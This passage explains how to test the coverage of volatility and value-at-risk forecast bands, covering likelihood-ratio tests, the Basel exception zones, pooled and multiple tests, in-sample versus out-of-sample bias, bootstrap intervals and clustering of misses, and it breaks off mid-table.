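$$LR = 2\left[x \ln\frac{x/n}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p}\right].$$

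The test statistic is zero when the observed success rate equals the nominal rate and grows as the two move apart in either direction. If the true success rate equals the nominal rate, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, and exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a forecaster's 95 percent bands miss 35 times in 500 forecasts. The success rate is 93.0 percent, and the statistic is

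$$2\left[35\ln\frac{0.07}{0.05} + 465\ln\frac{0.93}{0.95}\right] = 2\,(11.777 - 9.894) = 3.77.$$

The statistic is just below the critical value of 3.84, so the test does not reject the forecast at the 5 percent level. One more miss would have raised it to 4.51. A cruder test divides the excess of ten misses by its standard deviation of 4.87. This gives 2.05, which is above the critical value of 1.96, so that test does reject the forecast. Since two textbook tests give opposite results on the same forecast, neither result deserves much weight.

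The likelihood-ratio test doesn't reject any long-run miss rate between just under 5 percent and about 9.5 percent. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the band is right, because its long-run success rate could be the nominal 95 percent or as low as about 90.5 percent, which would mean nearly twice the nominal number of misses.

### When misses are few

The critical value of 3.84 is approximate. It comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is continuous, but the statistic can take only certain values because the number of misses must be whole. The approximation works fairly well for 35 misses in 500 forecasts. It gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the nominal rate is right) of 5.2 percent, compared with an exact value of 6.5 percent. The exact value is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 35 or more misses and of 16 or fewer, the outcomes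 for which the statistic is at least as large.

At 99 percent coverage over 250 days, the approximation is poor. The statistic exceeds 3.84 if there are seven or more misses, which happens to a correct forecast 1.4 percent of the time. With no misses, the first term contains $0 \times \ln 0$, which is defined as zero here, and the statistic is 5.03, so the test rejects the forecast as too cautious. A correct forecast has no misses in 8.1 percent of 250-day periods. In total, the test rejects a correct forecast 9.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

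Software that tries to take the logarithm of zero produces an error instead. In *Testing interval forecasts*, Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) could compute the statistic for only 92 percent of 10,000 simulated samples of this kind. In those samples, the test rejected the correct forecast 1.3 percent of the time. So its false-alarm rate can be almost twice the intended rate or about a quarter of it, depending on how the programmer treats a year without misses.

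Exact binomial probabilities avoid the problem for a single success rate. For more complicated statistics, Dumitrescu and colleagues use Jean-Marie Dufour's simulation method. The analyst simulates, say, 9,999 series of independent misses at the nominal miss rate and computes the statistic for each. To get the p-value, the analyst counts the simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, adds one, and divides by 10,000. Whole-number counts produce many ties, which the method breaks at random.

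### How often a wrong forecast passes

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong forecast. If predicted volatility is 10 percent too low, 95 percent bands for normal returns have a true success rate of 92.2 percent. The likelihood-ratio test rejects these bands about 48 percent of the time with 250 forecasts, 71 percent with 500 and 94 percent with 1,000. If predicted volatility is correct but returns have heavy tails, the true success rate is 94.7 percent, which is so close to 95 percent that the test has almost no power at any realistic sample size.

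Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, reports Kupiec's finding that the test has low power even in moderately large samples. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, measured this power for the 99 percent value at risk over 250 days. He simulated returns from a normal GARCH(1,1) model 1,000 times and tested seven wrong models on them, using simulated critical values instead of 3.84.

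| Wrong model | Rejected (percent) |
|---|---|
| Constant normal, variance a third too low | 52.3 |
| Constant normal, correct long-run variance | 21.4 |
| Constant t distribution, 6 degrees of freedom | 30.5 |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 23.2 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.94$ | 5.1 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 10.3 |
| GARCH with a t distribution, 6 degrees of freedom | 81.7 |

The first model's volatility is 18 percent too low, yet it passes the test almost half the time. The two EWMA models pass most often, but that matters less because their variances stay close to the true ones. It is more serious that the test rejects a constant normal distribution with the right long-run variance only about a fifth of the time, because that model ignores every change in volatility.

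The model with the highest rejection rate is too cautious. Its rejection rate is consistent with a t distribution left at its natural variance of 1.5, which would put the value at risk 35 percent too far out. Such a model would go a year without an exception about 81 percent of the time, so the test's success in rejecting it seems to depend almost entirely on how the test treats years with no exceptions.

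### The Basel exception count

Bank regulators have built a rule around this problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has each bank that uses its own risk model count the exceptions to its one-day 99 percent value at risk over 250 trading days. The count affects the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. In the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, as it stood in August 2026, the scale was:

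| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | Rises with each exception, from 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | At least 10 | 2.00 |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the boundaries with binomial probabilities. A model whose true coverage equals the nominal 99 percent has five or more exceptions in 10.8 percent of years, and ten or more in about 0.03 percent. A model with 98 percent coverage has twice the nominal rate of exceptions but still falls in the green zone in 43.9 percent of years. At 97 percent coverage, the figure is 12.8 percent. Raising the threshold would reject fewer accurate models but accept more inaccurate ones. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both errors low, and chose three zones instead.

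A model with 96 percent coverage lands in the green zone 2.7 percent of the time, so the guidance can fairly describe the chance of wrongly accepting such a model as small. The description does not fit a model with 98 percent coverage. If returns are normal, 98 percent coverage means predicted volatility is about 12 percent too low, and a bank using such a model has a good chance of facing no penalty.

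The Committee intended the higher multipliers to bring a model back to 99 percent coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98 percent coverage, and under normality the 99th percentile is 1.13 times the 98th, which matches the ratio of the multipliers, 1.70 to 1.50. At ten exceptions, the normal calculation and the Committee's scale both give 1.33. The Committee writes that concern about fat tails also influenced the increments, but that is hard to see in the numbers. With a t distribution of 5 degrees of freedom, five exceptions would require an increase of 22 percent, not 13.

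Under the rule, banks count exceptions once against actual profit and loss and once against the hypothetical result of leaving the previous day's positions unchanged, and the larger count applies. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception. Both provisions make false alarms more likely than the binomial table implies.

The limits for a single trading desk are much looser. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99th percentile, or more than 30 at the 97.5th, within twelve months. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99th percentile, so it would almost never exceed 12 by chance. But according to the Committee's binomial table, a desk whose true coverage is 95 percent, and which therefore has five times as many exceptions as it should, would stay within the limit of 12 in 51.8 percent of years.

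The rule applies only where a country has adopted it and a bank has chosen to use its own model. The European Commission decided in June to delay the new framework until the end of 2029, unless governments or the European Parliament veto the delay, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the American version was a proposal without a deadline. UBS and Bank of Montreal are among the banks already under the new rules, but both chose the regulator's standard formula over their own models, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). Risk managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*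 (Wilkes, 2026). The older US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *VaR-based measure* (2014), had the same zone boundaries, with multipliers from 3.00 to 4.00.

### Pooling many assets

Since one asset yields so few misses, analysts often pool the forecasts for many assets. Fifty stocks over 250 days give 12,500 forecasts, and the binomial formula then gives a standard error of only 0.19 percentage points at 95 percent coverage. But the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, and they are far from it, since a market crash can push dozens of stocks out of their bands on the same day.

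If every pair of $m$ stocks has the same correlation $\rho$ between its misses, the variance of a day's miss rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The pooled forecasts therefore carry as much information per day as $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent ones. With 50 stocks and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 4.6. The 12,500 forecasts are equivalent to about 1,160 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 0.64 points, more than three times the naive one. Adding more stocks would help little, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only five independent forecasts a day.

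The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between misses, which is lower than the correlation between returns. If returns are normal and two stocks' returns have a correlation of about 0.6, the misses of their 95 percent bands have a correlation of 0.2.

An analyst can avoid estimating $\rho$ by calculating the share of stocks that missed on each day, then dividing the standard deviation of these daily shares by the square root of the number of days. This method allows for any correlation between stocks on the same day but still treats the days as independent.

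The adjustment changes how we should read the Johannesburg results of Kyakutwika and Bartlett. Their 34,920 forecasts had a success rate of 95.7 percent at the 95 percent level. The naive standard error is 0.12 points, which puts the excess at six standard errors. If the misses of the 40 stocks had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.35 points and the excess only about two standard errors. With the same correlation, the ten-point excess at the 50 percent level would still be about 13 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Hendricks's averages need similar caution because his 1,000 portfolios all contained the same eight currencies.

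### Tables with many cells

Analysts who don't pool usually report a success rate for each asset, and some of these rates can fail a test by chance even when the forecasts are correct. If 50 forecasts are all correct and each test has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an average of 2.5 will fail. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 92 percent. Correlation between assets doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster, so one table may contain none and another ten. An analyst who picks the worst result in the table and tests it as if it were the only one will find faults in correct forecasts.

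The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so with 50 stocks each is tested at the 0.1 percent level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, however the stocks are correlated, as long as the individual p-values are exact. But the correction lowers the tests' power. For 95 percent bands over 250 days, a stock would need 26 misses to fail on the high side, compared with 20 without the correction. With normal returns and predicted volatility 10 percent too low, a stock would reach 26 misses only about 8 percent of the time.

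Returns on Naspers, one of the 40 Johannesburg stocks, fell outside their 99 percent bands on about 18 of 873 days. A correct forecast would average 8.7 misses, and the probability of 18 or more is about 0.4 percent. That would be striking if Naspers were the only stock, but it does not meet the standard corrected for 40 stocks. The excess coverage of its 50 percent bands, however, is 11 percentage points, or 6.6 standard errors, and would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

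### Testing several levels together

Because the rows of a table overlap, an analyst can't add up their test statistics. Pearson's chi-squared test instead uses the number of returns between neighbouring multiples. For example, it could be applied to 500 standardised returns with about the frequencies of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, where the forecaster assumed normality.

| Size of standardised return | Number under normality | Actual number | Squared difference divided by number under normality |
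|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 341.3 | 373 | 2.9 |
| 1 to 1.96 | 133.7 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 1.96 to 2.576 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Above 2.576 | 5 | 11 | 7.2 |

The last column adds up to 19.4. This is well above 7.81, the critical value at the 5 percent level with three multiples, so the test rejects the forecast. The 95 percent row alone would not have suggested a problem, because it has 27 misses and a correct forecast would average 25.

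Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, prove that Pearson's statistic equals the one that combines the coverage errors at all the levels and allows for their correlations, so working with the separate ranges loses no information.

They also measured how much power the extra levels add. In their simulations, a risk manager assumes normal losses, but the true distribution is a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance. With 750 days of data, a test of the 99 percent value at risk alone rejected the manager's model 33.9 percent of the time. Pearson's test at the 95, 99 and 99.5 percent levels rejected it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 40.3 percent of the time when the lowest level was 98.5 percent instead of 95.

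Combining levels can also reduce power. When Gordy and McNeil gave each day a score equal to the number of levels its loss exceeded, and tested only the average score, the rejection rate for the wider set of levels fell to 10.7 percent. The shortage of exceptions at 95 percent largely cancelled the excess at 99 and 99.5. Pearson's test avoids this because it squares the differences before adding them.

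US regulators have the data for such tests. Until 2013, US banks reported only their exceptions at the 99 percent level. Since then they have had to report the probability integral transform for each trading day, from which regulators can work out the exceptions at every level. Gordy and McNeil still advise against choosing levels for power alone, because the most powerful tests often put heavy weight on the most extreme levels, where one or two very large losses can decide the result.

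## Why do in-sample and out-of-sample success rates differ?

A success rate is in-sample if it comes from the returns a forecaster used to fit or choose the model, and out-of-sample if it comes from returns used for neither. Both rates vary by chance, but fitting also moves the in-sample rate towards its target, while estimation errors and changes in the market move the out-of-sample rate away from it.

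In-sample and out-of-sample success rates can differ widely. In Goldani's forecasts of Apple's share price, the typical error was about 1.7 times as large on the test data as on the training data. If the errors were normally distributed, a band of plus or minus 1.96 times the typical training error would have covered 95 percent of the training prices but only about 75 percent of the test prices.

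### Fitting sets the scale

Forecasters usually fit a GARCH model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the past returns most probable. For normal returns with a mean of zero, this amounts to minimising

$$Q = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\ln\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{r_t^2}{\hat\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of returns in the fitting data. The first term penalises forecasts that are too high and the second penalises forecasts that are too low.

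Now multiply $\omega$, $\alpha$ and the starting variance by a number $c$ and leave $\beta$ alone. The GARCH recursion then multiplies every predicted variance by $c$, so $Q$ changes to

$$Q(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\ln c + \ln\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{z_t^2}{c}\right].$$

Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $N/c - \sum z_t^2/c^2$. If the original parameters were the best ones, this derivative must be zero at $c = 1$, which gives

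$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_t^2 = 1.$$

The average squared standardised return is therefore one in the fitting data, however poorly the model describes the market. It may differ slightly from one because software usually sets the starting variance by a separate rule. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2000), in *Forecasting Returns and Volatilities in GARCH Processes Using the Bootstrap*, fitted a GARCH(1,1) model to about four years of daily returns on the Spanish share index IBEX-35, and the standardised returns had a standard deviation of 0.993.

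An in-sample table can still show that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, because many distributions have an average square of one. But it can hardly show that predicted volatility is too high or too low on average, since the fit has already removed that error. By contrast, an EWMA with a decay factor fixed at 0.94 has no scale to fit, so its success rate on past returns is close to an out-of-sample rate, as long as the forecaster didn't choose 0.94 by looking at those returns.

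### Estimation noise

Suppose daily returns are independent and normal, with a known mean of zero and a constant volatility $\sigma$. The forecaster estimates the variance as the average squared return over the last $N$ days. Then $N\hat\sigma^2/\sigma^2$ is a sum of $N$ squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom. The next day's standardised return is

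$$\frac{r}{\hat\sigma} = \frac{r/\sigma}{\sqrt{\chi^2_N/N}}.$$

The numerator is standard normal and independent of the denominator, so the ratio follows Student's t distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, this time without rescaling to unit variance. With a 20-day window, a band with $k = 1.96$ covers 93.6 percent of returns instead of 95. This shortfall comes entirely from the imprecision of estimating volatility from 20 returns, since the model is right and the market has not changed.

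Underestimating volatility lowers coverage more than overestimating it by the same percentage raises it, so the two errors don't cancel. For this band, an estimate 20 percent too low reduces coverage by 6.7 points, to 88.3 percent, while one 20 percent too high raises it by only 3.1 points, to 98.1 percent.

The result differs if the return is one of the 20 in the window, because a large return then also raises the volatility estimate it is divided by. The next table gives the expected success rate, in percent, for each case.

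| Days in window | $k=1.96$, in-sample | $k=1.96$, out-of-sample | $k=2.576$, in-sample | $k=2.576$, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| 50 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 250 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

With a 20-day window, the 99 percent band misses 0.6 percent of returns in-sample and 1.8 percent out-of-sample. With 250 days, the difference almost disappears. A forecaster who must use a short window can take the multiple from the t distribution instead of the normal. For a 95 percent band and 20 days, this raises the multiple from 1.96 to 2.09. An EWMA with $\lambda = 0.94$ is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 32 days, so under the same assumptions it would cover about 94.1 percent of returns at $k = 1.96$.

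Estimation error in a GARCH model's parameters reduces coverage only slightly on average. Pascual and colleagues simulated 1,000 series from a known GARCH(1,1) model with normal errors, fitted the model to each, and measured how many of 1,000 simulated next-day returns fell inside its 95 percent interval. Average coverage was 94.7 percent when the model was fitted to 300 days and 95.0 percent when it was fitted to 1,000.

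Coverage varies around the average from one fit to the next. With 300 days, its standard deviation across the simulated series was 2.2 percentage points. Measuring coverage on only 1,000 outcomes adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and subtracting the variance of that noise leaves a standard deviation of 2.1 points. So even when the correct model is fitted to 300 days of returns, a "95 percent" band for tomorrow could easily have a true coverage of 92 or 97 percent. With 1,000 days, the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

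### Choosing a model by its success rate

A forecaster can also fit the success rate directly by picking the multiple of volatility that would have covered 95 percent of past returns. The in-sample rate is then 95 percent by construction and provides no evidence about the band.

Choosing among models has a similar effect. Suppose 20 candidate bands all have a true coverage of 93 percent, and the forecaster keeps the one whose success rate over 250 days is closest to 95 percent. Each candidate has about a 10 percent chance of 12 or 13 misses, which is as close to 95 percent as 250 days allow. If the candidates' results were independent, the chance that at least one came this close would be 88 percent. Models tested on the same returns tend to miss on the same days, so the real chance is lower, but the chosen band's success rate will still tend to be closer to 95 percent than its future coverage.

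Success rates can depend heavily on the choice of settings. Barigozzi and Hallin tested 16 versions of their main method, a factor model that uses the joint movements of all 90 stocks. The versions differed in how much past data they used to set the edges of the bands and in how they treated very small shocks. Success rates ranged from 67.1 to 78.2 percent for the 68 percent bands, and from 94.0 to 96.1 percent for the 95 percent bands. Barigozzi and Hallin then recommended the versions that had worked best at each level. They printed the results for all 16, but a fair test of the recommended versions would need returns from after the study's last day in September 2013.

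### Changes in the market

Even a perfect fit to the past can fail if the market changes afterwards. Suppose the daily variance of returns doubles from 1 to 2 squared percentage points, which raises volatility from 1 to 1.41 percent. If a forecaster keeps using the old volatility estimate, the coverage of the 95 percent band falls to 83.4 percent.

A GARCH forecast adapts to most of this change even if the forecaster never refits the parameters. If the average squared return is $V$, averaging both sides of the recursion gives a long-run average predicted variance of $(\omega + \alpha V)/(1-\beta)$. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, this equals $0.2 + 0.8V$, which is correct at $V = 1$. At $V = 2$ it is 1.8, so predicted volatility is only about 5 percent too low, and coverage would be about 93.7 percent, ignoring daily variation in the forecasts. The remaining error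 comes from the constant $\omega$, which an EWMA lacks, so the EWMA's average predicted variance would eventually equal $V$.

A change in market conditions can also raise the out-of-sample success rate. If a model is fitted to a crisis and tested in a calm period, its intervals can cover more returns than intended. This is one reason a rate above its target doesn't prove that the method is cautious.

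### Tests that only look out-of-sample

Many tests score forecasts on later returns but let information from those returns leak into the forecasts. Most often, the tester estimates the parameters once on the whole series and then reports the success rate for its final part. In the example above, let the variance be 1 in the first half of the data and 2 in the second half. A constant-volatility forecaster who fits to both halves gets a variance of 1.5, and the 95 percent band covers 91.0 percent of the second half. Fitting to the first half alone gives 83.4 percent coverage, so the leak makes the shortfall from 95 percent look about two thirds smaller than it is.

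Barigozzi and Hallin re-estimated most of their model each day, but they chose the number of factors and two smoothing settings from the full sample, including the test years. This probably had little effect on the out-of-sample success rates, because these settings are a few whole numbers and were not chosen using success rates. Their choice of stocks may matter more, because a panel with complete data from 2000 to 2013 can't include a company that collapsed in 2008, such as Lehman Brothers, so it leaves out some of the worst misses.

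Data cleaning can leak information too. Before fitting their GARCH model, Pascual and colleagues estimated and removed the effects of four extreme events, including a sharp fall after the Spanish election of March 1996. The standardised returns then had a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3.15, close to the normal distribution's value of 3. Removing these effects is reasonable for describing the index's usual behaviour, but nobody could have done it in advance, so a success rate from the cleaned returns would be too high.

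The dating error described earlier for the EWMA is harder to spot. If a 20-day window also includes the day being forecast, it produces the success rates in the in-sample columns of the table above. The error raises the success rate from 93.6 to 95.3 percent, which looks like an improvement.

#### Dividing by volatility that nobody knew yet

Some analysts divide each day's return by its realised volatility, the square root of the sum of that day's squared intraday returns. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2000) did this for two major dollar exchange rates in *Exchange Rate Returns Standardized by Realized Volatility are (Nearly) Gaussian*. The standardised returns were very nearly normal, whereas dividing by volatility from ARCH-type models usually leaves fat tails. Success rates based on realised volatility would therefore look excellent at almost every multiple, but no forecaster could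 have issued those bands, because realised volatility is known only after the day ends.

Dividing by realised volatility makes the tails disappear because a large move also raises the volatility it is divided by. Suppose a currency falls by 6 percent in one half-hour and moves by 0.2 percent in each of the other 47, with the small moves cancelling out. Realised volatility is $\sqrt{36 + 47 \times 0.04}$, or 6.15 percent, so the standardised return is −0.98, which counts as a success at $k = 1$. With a forecast of 1.2 percent from the evening before, it would have been −5, a large miss.

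Andersen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the different information used in the two measures of volatility. Their result suggests that much of the excess weight in the tails comes from changes in volatility that models fail to predict, but it is not evidence that normal multiples work for forecasts.

#### Used holdouts and pretrained models

A holdout is a set of returns that the forecaster keeps for a final test. It stops being out-of-sample once the forecaster uses its results to choose or change the model. As calculated earlier, a 95 percent band whose volatility estimate is 10 percent too low passes the likelihood-ratio test about 52 percent of the time with 250 forecasts. If a forecaster tried three such bands and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 89 percent of the time. Versions of the same model tend to pass or fail together, so the actual chance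 that at least one passes is between 52 and 89 percent.

Pretrained forecasting models raise a further problem, because their developers may have trained them on returns from the test period. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested six such models, without further training, on five large US stocks from August 2024 to February 2026. This rules out leaks from their own fitting but not from the developers' training data. The papers that introduced two of the models, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, date from 2025, after the test period had begun, so those models' training data could include part of it.

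In the study, Moirai 2.0 reduced the average absolute error for Google's stock by 22.9 percent compared with a forecast of zero, which looks too good. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves note that models in this field typically explain less than 1 percent of the variance of daily stock returns, which would reduce the absolute error by only about half a percent. Possible explanations include overlap between the test data and the model's training data, and an error in the evaluation. The study did not test intervals, but the same doubt would apply to their success rates. The safest test of a pretrained model uses only returns from after its training data ends.

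### Fixed, expanding and rolling estimation

A forecaster can estimate a model's parameters in three ways during a test. A fixed scheme estimates them once. An expanding scheme re-estimates them regularly on all data so far, and a rolling scheme does so on only the most recent data, such as the last 500 days. None of these schemes leaks future data into a forecast if each estimate uses only returns from before the forecast period.

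The fixed scheme takes little computation and is easy to check, but its parameters go out of date. VOLARE, an online archive of volatility data, uses it for short tests. Cipollini, Cruciani and colleagues (2026) explain in *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)* that the site estimates each model once on at least 750 days of data and then forecasts volatility for up to 22 days. It sets the edges of its intervals from in-sample errors, which tend to be slightly too small. With so much fitting data and such a short test, neither the fixed parameters nor the in-sample errors should distort the intervals much. However, 22 forecasts are far too few to measure a success rate, since a correct 95 percent interval would miss only 1.1 times on average.

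Choosing between expanding and rolling windows means trading off noise against outdated data. Barigozzi and Hallin compared the two for estimating the edges of their bands. In the version with no special treatment of small shocks, edges based on the last 504 days gave success rates of 67.1, 94.1 and 98.5 percent at nominal levels of 68, 95 and 99 percent. Edges based on all past data gave 70.1, 95.1 and 98.8 percent.

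They conclude that using the entire history is not the best strategy, possibly because the distribution of shocks changes over time. The results for the 68 percent bands fit that conclusion, but at 95 and 99 percent the full history came closer to the target in this version, because the extreme edges need more data. With only 126 days, the 99 percent band ran from the smallest to the largest past value. Even if the distribution of shocks never changed, such a band would cover a new value only 125/127, or 98.4 percent, of the time. The actual rate was 98.1 percent. A forecaster may therefore do better with a short window for volatility and a long one for the multiples.

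### A sound procedure

The following steps prevent most of these errors:

1. Set aside the last part of the data before calculating any success rates.
2. Use the earlier part to choose the model, the multiples, the window length and the dates for refitting.
3. Go through the test period one day at a time. Save each band before loading the return it is meant to cover.
4. Count the misses once, and report how many versions of the model you tried.
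5. Publish the in-sample and out-of-sample tables side by side, with the number of forecasts in each.

You can catch many leaks in the code by replacing all returns from some date onwards with random numbers and running the program again. Every forecast for that date and earlier should stay exactly the same. If any of them changes, the program is using future data.

The next table compares in-sample and out-of-sample success rates for a hypothetical model fitted to 2,000 days and tested on the next 500. As in the earlier example of a forecast with two faults, standardised returns have heavy tails ($\nu = 5$) and the forecaster assumes normality. Here, however, predicted volatility is right on average in the fitting period and 10 percent too low in the test period. The rates are expected values, in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

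| Multiple $k$ | Nominal coverage | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 70.2 | −4.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.96 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 92.8 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2.576 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 97.0 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

As before, the out-of-sample rate at $k = 1$ is misleading unless it is compared with the in-sample rate. Fitting sets the average scale correctly in sample, so in-sample departures from the nominal rates mostly reflect the shape of the distribution. The success rate is lower out of sample in every row, which suggests that the volatility forecasts were too low in the test period. The drop is clearest at $k = 1$, where it is about two standard errors. The standard errors assume that all misses are independent, so the evidence may be weaker than this.

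### How estimated parameters distort coverage tests

The usual coverage test treats the forecaster's estimated parameters as the true ones. Escanciano and Olmo (2010), in *Backtesting parametric value-at-risk with estimation risk*, show that this can make the test misleading, because errors in the estimates add to the variation in the number of misses.

The effect is easy to calculate for constant volatility and normal returns. A volatility estimate from $N$ days has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, or 4.5 percent for 250 days. At $k = 1.96$, each percent of error in volatility changes the miss rate by about 0.23 percentage points. If the forecaster never updates the estimate, every band in the test shares the same error. The variance of the miss rate over $n$ test days is then approximately

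$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{[2k\varphi(k)]^2}{2N},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The first term is the usual binomial variance and the second comes from estimation. Testing for longer shrinks only the first term, so a long test can be more misleading than a short one.

| Days used to fit | Days tested | Binomial standard error (points) | Full standard error (points) | False alarms in a 5 percent test (percent) |
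|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 27 |

A false alarm here means rejecting a model whose form is right but whose volatility estimate contains ordinary sampling error. Escanciano and Olmo corrected the test for this sampling error. In their simulations, the corrected test could have a more accurate false-alarm rate and more power. They also applied it to the S&P 500 and found that the correction matters for the capital that the Basel rules require.

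Whether to use the correction depends on the question. A researcher testing whether returns follow a GARCH model should use it, because estimation error doesn't make the model wrong. A bank checking whether its published bands covered 99 percent of losses should not, because an estimation error costs it as much as any other error.

Escanciano and Olmo, in *Specification Tests in Parametric Value-at-Risk Models*, warn that out-of-sample results can be spurious unless the analyst first tests in-sample whether the model is adequate.

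### What bootstrap intervals add

A forecaster can try to include estimation error in the band instead of adjusting the test. Pascual and colleagues do this with a bootstrap, which builds artificial data by resampling real data. They fit a GARCH model and collect its standardised returns. They then draw from these at random to create an artificial series of the same length, and refit the model to this series to get slightly different parameters. With the new parameters and the actual recent returns, they predict tomorrow's volatility and multiply it by another randomly drawn standardised return. After 999 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the edges of a 95 percent band.

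The bootstrap changes both the shape of the distribution and the treatment of the parameters. To separate the two effects, Pascual and colleagues also tested a version that never refits the model. The next table gives the average coverage of one-day bands, in percent, when the simulated errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

| Nominal coverage | Days of data | Normal multiples | Bootstrap without refitting | Bootstrap with refitting |
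|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300 | 83.2 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| 99 | 300 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| 99 | 3,000 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

Almost all of the bootstrap's improvement comes from accounting for the shape of the error distribution. More data brings the bootstrap bands closer to their targets but doesn't correct the normal multiples. Refitting makes little difference because parameter uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty of a single day's return. When the simulated errors were normal, the bootstrap had no advantage. With 300 days of data, its 95 percent bands covered 94.5 percent of returns, compared with 94.7 percent for normal multiples.

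Refitting did matter for a very lopsided distribution. With 300 days of data and exponential errors, which have a hard lower limit, the 99 percent bands covered 97.6 percent of outcomes without refitting and 99.0 percent with it. Outcomes cluster just above the limit, so a small error in volatility can leave many of them outside the band. For example, if predicted volatility is 5 percent too low, about 5 percent of outcomes fall below the band's lower edge, instead of the intended 0.5 percent. Real returns rarely have such a limit, so this result matters less in practice.

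A bootstrap band can also have accurate coverage on average but not on individual series. *Block Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for GARCH Processes* (Beyaztas and Beyaztas, 2020) compares the method of Pascual and colleagues with several that resample blocks of consecutive days. With 3,000 days of simulated data, average coverage of the 95 percent bands was 94.6 percent for the Pascual method and 94.8 percent for a standard block method. But the standard deviation of coverage across simulated series was 1.1 points for the Pascual method and 4.5 points for the block method. The widths of the block method's bands also varied less than half as much, which suggests that they barely responded to current volatility. A version that kept the blocks in their original order reduced the standard deviation of coverage to 1.5 points.

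## Do the misses cluster, and does the rate hold in turbulent markets?

Suppose 90 percent of the days in a sample are calm and the rest are turbulent. A forecaster's 95 percent intervals contain the return on 97 percent of the calm days and 77 percent of the turbulent ones. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95 percent, which matches the target. But the miss rate is 3 percent on calm days and 23 percent on turbulent days, so nearly half of all misses fall on a tenth of the days.

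Whether this is a fault depends on what the forecaster could have known. If nobody could have recognised a turbulent day the evening before, the chance of a miss was 5 percent every evening and the bands kept their promise. If recent returns or option prices gave a warning, the bands were too narrow on days when the forecaster had reason to widen them. Conditional coverage rules out this second case. With $I_t = 1$ for a miss on day $t$ and 0 for a success, it requires

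$$\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid \Omega_{t-1}) = p \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $\Omega_{t-1}$ is the information available when the forecaster issued the band and $p$ is the promised miss rate.

Christoffersen split this requirement into two parts. The misses must occur at the stated rate, and they must be independent, so that past misses don't help predict later ones. If $\Omega_{t-1}$ contains only the record of earlier misses and successes, meeting both parts is equivalent to conditional coverage. If it also contains, say, the day of the week or the level of predicted volatility, a band can meet both parts and still lack conditional coverage.

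### Do misses follow misses?

Christoffersen's test of independence compares the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on days after a success. It is also called the Markov test because it models the sequence of successes and misses as a first-order Markov chain, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. Malecka (2021) calls it the industry standard for testing conditional coverage.

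Take the earlier case of 35 misses in 500 forecasts with 95 percent bands, which narrowly passed the likelihood-ratio test of the rate. Suppose that 8 of the 35 misses came on the day directly after another miss, and that the first and last days were successes. The 500 days form 499 pairs of neighbouring days:

| Previous day | Successes | Misses | Total | Miss rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
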